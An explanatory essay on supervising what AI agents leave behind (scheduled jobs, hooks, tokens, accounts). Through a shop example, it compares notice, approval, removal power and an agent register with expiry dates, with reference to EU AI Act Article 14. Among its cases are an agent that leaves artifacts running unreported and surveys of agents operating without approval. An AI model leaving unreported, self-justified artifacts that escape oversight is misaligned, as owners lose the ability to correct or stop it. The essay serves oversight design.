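*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates a person's capability from the feasibility of an intervention. Capability covers the person's authority, skills, willingness and understanding. Feasibility covers whether a measure is available, whether it would address the risk, and how much effort, money or disruption it would involve. A shop owner with the password might still find that closing the account cancels a delivery she has paid for. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real but unattractive options like this one from "pseudo-options", which only seem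 to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. "Reply 'stop price updates'" is a pseudo-option if no program reads her reply.

A platform can test whether the stop command works. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something remains only a claim until someone has used or tested it. When the agent creates the hourly job, the platform could send the stop command once, confirm that both the job and the hook have stopped, and restart them. The notice could then state that the command works, so the shop owner wouldn't be testing it for the first time on a day when her prices were wrong.

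Notifying someone who has no power to act can also shift the blame to her. If something goes wrong with the supplier account, the company that sells the agent can point out that it told her. By Sterz and colleagues' definition, she isn't morally responsible for something she had no power to change, although they warn against reading the definition as a legal one. People in her position may also feel that they aren't responsible. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had a choice. The experiment measured how participants felt, not what they knew, but it suggests that a notice that offers no choice may leave its reader feeling less informed.

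### People who have moved on, or who want the harm

The shop assistant who approved the hourly job in the spring met every condition then, since he understood the job and could delete it. When he left in August, the shop lost his knowledge and his access, but the job kept running. Under the notice rule, the job still counts as supervised because someone received notice.

An owner who stays may still stop supervising. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving cars. The job is so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind wanders, which makes the oversight ineffective. An hourly job that works correctly for six months demands even less attention.

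In other cases, the principal knows everything and approves. Suppose the shop owner has the agent set up a nightly job that posts a false bad review of the toy shop across the street. She understands the job and could stop it at any time. In one sense she is supervising it very well, but on Sterz's account she isn't an effective overseer because she wants to cause the harm, like the racist in their example who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings of applicants of colour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that interface designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. The notice is still useful as evidence that she knew, so she can't blame the agent.

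An artifact can harm others even when no one intends it to. Suppose the shop owner wants up-to-date prices and agrees to a job that fetches the supplier's list every second instead of every hour. The supplier's small website slows down for its other customers. The owner received notice and approved the job, but those customers were neither told nor asked, and she had no authority to agree for them.

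Telling the principal about the burden a job puts on somebody else might help, since she may not have thought of it. But she would still be judging a job that benefits her. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in a manager who has to prevent unfair hiring decisions and also recruit the apparently best candidates. The manager may be able to prevent unfair decisions only by doing worse at recruiting those candidates.

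### A harmless file that nobody mentioned

To test whether notice is necessary, suppose the agent cleans up on Friday. It cancels the token, closes the account, and deletes the hourly job and the hook, but forgets the cached price list and doesn't mention it. Under the notice rule, the file is unsupervised and must be removed.

It is hard to say what the shop owner has lost. The file holds last week's public prices, and nothing reads it. If oversight is meant to reduce risk, there is no risk here for her to reduce. A message about the file would have taken her a few seconds to read and changed nothing.

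A defender of the rule can reply that the agent would usually be the one deciding which files are harmless. This is a good reason to have the platform decide instead, using a fixed test such as whether any program reads the file and whether it contains personal data, but it doesn't justify requiring notice for files that pass.

Leftovers can also be kept under control without anyone knowing about them. If the laptop empties the agent's folder every month, the file will disappear even though the shop owner never heard of it. A time limit works less well for things that act. A job that ends by itself after a day can still overwrite a day's prices while nobody is watching it.

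So notice seems necessary only for artifacts that can act or give access to something. Even for artifacts that act, supervision needs a responsible person who knows about them, and this could be a contractor the shop owner has appointed.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, contains a legal account of oversight that also goes well beyond notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must enable the people assigned to oversight to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

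1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
2. stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in 2024. They match the provisions on overriding and stopping with causal power and self-control, and those on understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent because the law deals with what people do, not why, though heavy penalties give people a reason to comply. A person who merely knew that a high-risk system was running would fall far short of Article 14, while an overseer who could do all five things it lists but wanted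 the harm might satisfy its wording.

Article 14 doesn't cover the shop owner's price updates because it applies only to high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An amendment postponed the duties for these stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, doesn't change the wording of Article 14, but it lets the Commission limit how the article applies to products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

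An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk. Suppose a shop uses one for a hiring round, and afterwards a hook is still moving every new application into a "rejected" folder. Article 14 does not require anyone to report the hook as a leftover. It does require that someone be able to monitor and stop the hook if it is part of the system, or reverse it if it is only something the system produced. A stop button that halted the model but left the hook rejecting people would hardly bring the system to a safe state. Regulators and courts have not yet said how the article treats software that an agent writes and leaves behind.

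### How awareness expires

Knowledge of a job can lapse when an assistant leaves or when someone forgets. It can also become outdated, which is harder to notice because the person remembers the notice perfectly and the job hasn't changed. Suppose the shop owner agreed to the hourly job in the spring, and in October she connects the spreadsheet to a new online shop. From then on, the job sets the prices that customers pay, and the notice she read, though accurate in the spring, no longer describes the job's effects.

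Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem, "authorization decay", in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. A permission that was valid when granted can become stale, excessive or unclear because the task ends, the user changes her instructions, or the data becomes more sensitive. An expiry date on the access token solves only part of this, because the token may still work after the task ends, or may expire halfway through and force a new request for permission that doesn't restate the purpose. Surapani and colleagues would therefore also track the task's lifetime, the time of approval, the last check against the rules, and how often the action has run.

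Software can store a permission more easily than the reasons for it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight widely used coding agents and found that stored approvals can outlast the task and circumstances that justified them. In the shop, permission to change prices might be saved as a setting, while the time limit "until the sale ends" remains only in an old conversation.

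A program can check some of the circumstances each time it acts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a method that tests whether the conditions behind an approval still hold and blocks the action if they have changed. In another method, a sub-agent's authority lapses within a fixed time after its parent agent stops running, which would deal with many orphaned sub-agents. The survey found little work on authority and permissions, which only 72 of its 435 collected items address.

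Awareness of an artifact fades fairly quickly even on mild assumptions. If there is a 5% chance each month that the only person who knows about it leaves or forgets it, the chance that this person is still there and remembers it is 0.95¹², or about 54%, after a year and about 29% after two years.

Figures from a security vendor are consistent with this, though they measure something else. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the organisation. Tal Baron, the company's chief executive, says nobody removes unused agents because they have no owner.

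Arrakis sells security for agents, and its customers aren't a random sample of companies. Some agents run only quarterly, so 60 days without a run doesn't prove neglect. The 180-day figure is harder to explain that way, since a quarterly agent would normally have run by then. Neither figure measures how many people had received notice. A dormant agent's owner may know about it and be keeping it for the annual accounts.

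### The agent register

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an AI agent as a one-time instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on. The software stores the instruction but not its purpose. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered agents operating without approval, while only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting old ones down. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues advise treating its figures as rough.

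Their remedy is a register in which every agent has four things:

- a named owner;
- a one-line purpose, in the owner's own words;
- no more permissions than that purpose needs;
- an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it.

The monitoring system, never the agent itself, records what the agent did. "Telling the Principal" compares the register with a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited control that the giver can take back, and with a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless legislators renew it.

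In the manifest, the agent supplied the purpose line. An owner who has to write the purpose herself shows whether she understands it, and may include a condition that the agent would leave out. The shop owner would probably write "keep my prices the same as the supplier's until the sale ends". Anyone reading that on Saturday could tell that the job should have stopped.

The register lists agents, so the shop's agent would have an entry and the hook, token and hourly job would not. To deal with leftovers, it would have to cover every artifact that can act or give access. It also doesn't spell out what the owner must be able to do, so the shop's register could name an owner who has never had the laptop's password. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if a record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". They define control as the ability to detect a problem, challenge a decision and stop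 the system, with consequences for failing to do so.

### Does renewal restore supervision?

Under the notice rule, the hourly job keeps running if the shop owner ignores the notice, but with an expiry date it stops if she ignores a request to renew it. This protects her even when nobody is paying attention. It also covers the assistant who left in August, whose job would run only until the next expiry date.

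But useful artifacts stop as well. A nightly backup could lapse while she is on holiday, and she might not find out until the disk fails. The platform should therefore pause lapsed artifacts, as it would undeclared ones, and warn her separately when something that protects her data is about to end.

A renewal request is still a notice, with a button added, and people approve requests readily. Under the 5% assumption, renewal every three months would keep the chance that someone still knows about an artifact above 0.95³, or about 86%, but only if each renewal refreshed the owner's knowledge. If she clicks "renew" without reading, the register might show that she renewed in October when her knowledge of the artifact dates from April.

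The number of renewals also matters, because the shop owner can keep up with them only if most artifacts end with their task. With five agents, she gets about 40 new artifacts a day that can act or give access. If she kept them all for a year of 250 working days, she would have 10,000. Renewing those every three months would take 40,000 decisions a year, or 160 per working day, which would take 88 minutes a day at 33 seconds each. If she kept one artifact in 40, she would make four decisions a day, taking about two minutes.

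Some designs leave renewal to software. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every permission has a time limit, and an agent can't extend a permission when passing it on. For long-running work, a controller renews the permission at intervals and records each renewal. This limits how long someone could misuse a stolen permission, but the record can grow for years without a person looking at it.

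*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires a person, the owner, to give a standing authorization. This authorization can't perform any action itself. It only lets the software issue a short-lived permission for each run, under the rules in force at that moment. If the shop owner withdrew the authorization, the next hourly run would get no permission. She could reliably stop the job this way, but she would still have no reason to think about it. Withdrawing the authorization wouldn't stop a job in the laptop's own scheduler unless that job needed those permissions to work.

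Renewal comes closer to supervision when the owner has something to judge. A request could list what the job did since the last renewal, for example "changed 212 prices, 31 of which you had typed". It could also show her original purpose so she can say whether it still holds, and the platform could test the stop command before sending the request. For a change such as the new online shop, the request should come when the change happens, not at the next renewal date. Surapani and colleagues warn that if requests come too often, people tire and give broad, lasting approvals, and if they come too rarely, old permissions stay in force. No study in this literature has measured whether people who renew an artifact still understand it.

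### Four rules compared

The cases above distinguish four possible rules. All four require the agent to report what it leaves behind. The second also requires the principal to approve each artifact, and the third requires that she be able to remove it. The register is the version that covers every artifact that can act or give access.

| Case | Notice | Notice and approval | Notice and power to remove | Register with expiry |
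|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier account the owner can't close | Stays | Stays | Not permitted | Token ends; account stays |
| Hourly job known only to an assistant who has left | Stays | Stays | Stays, unless someone checks again | Stops at the next expiry date |
| False reviews that the owner wants | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay, under her name |
| Price requests that slow the supplier's site | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay, perhaps less often |
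| Harmless cached file nobody mentioned | Removed | Removed | Removed | Left alone |

Approval does no better than notice here because in the first four cases the principal either agreed or would have agreed. Approval helps with artifacts she would have refused. If the agent had asked her about the hook on Monday, she might have said that she wanted to keep the prices she typed.

Power to remove is the only requirement that settles the supplier account case, and it has to apply before the agent opens the account, because forbidding an account that nobody can close doesn't close it. The agent would have to hand over the password or find another way to get the prices. The rule fails in the case of the departed assistant if power is checked only once, since he had the laptop when he received the notice.

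The register is the best of the four on the departed assistant, because the job stops even if nobody remembers it. It does only half as well on the supplier account, where the shop's software can let its own token lapse but doesn't control the supplier's records. It doesn't list the cached file, because a file that nothing reads doesn't need an entry. Its limit on permissions might also help the supplier, since keeping prices current for a sale doesn't require a request every second.

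A combined rule would cover the first two cases. The agent could leave an active artifact only if a named person knew about it and could remove it, and the artifact would stop on a set date unless that person renewed it.

None of this would stop the false reviews, because every version leaves the decision to the principal, and here she is the problem. Someone outside the shop has to be able to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who outside an organisation checks its decisions, and what they can do when they disagree. The review site can delete the reviews, and the company that runs the agent can refuse to schedule them. The supplier can block the price requests, but would do better to talk to the shop first, so the job should send a contact address with each request.
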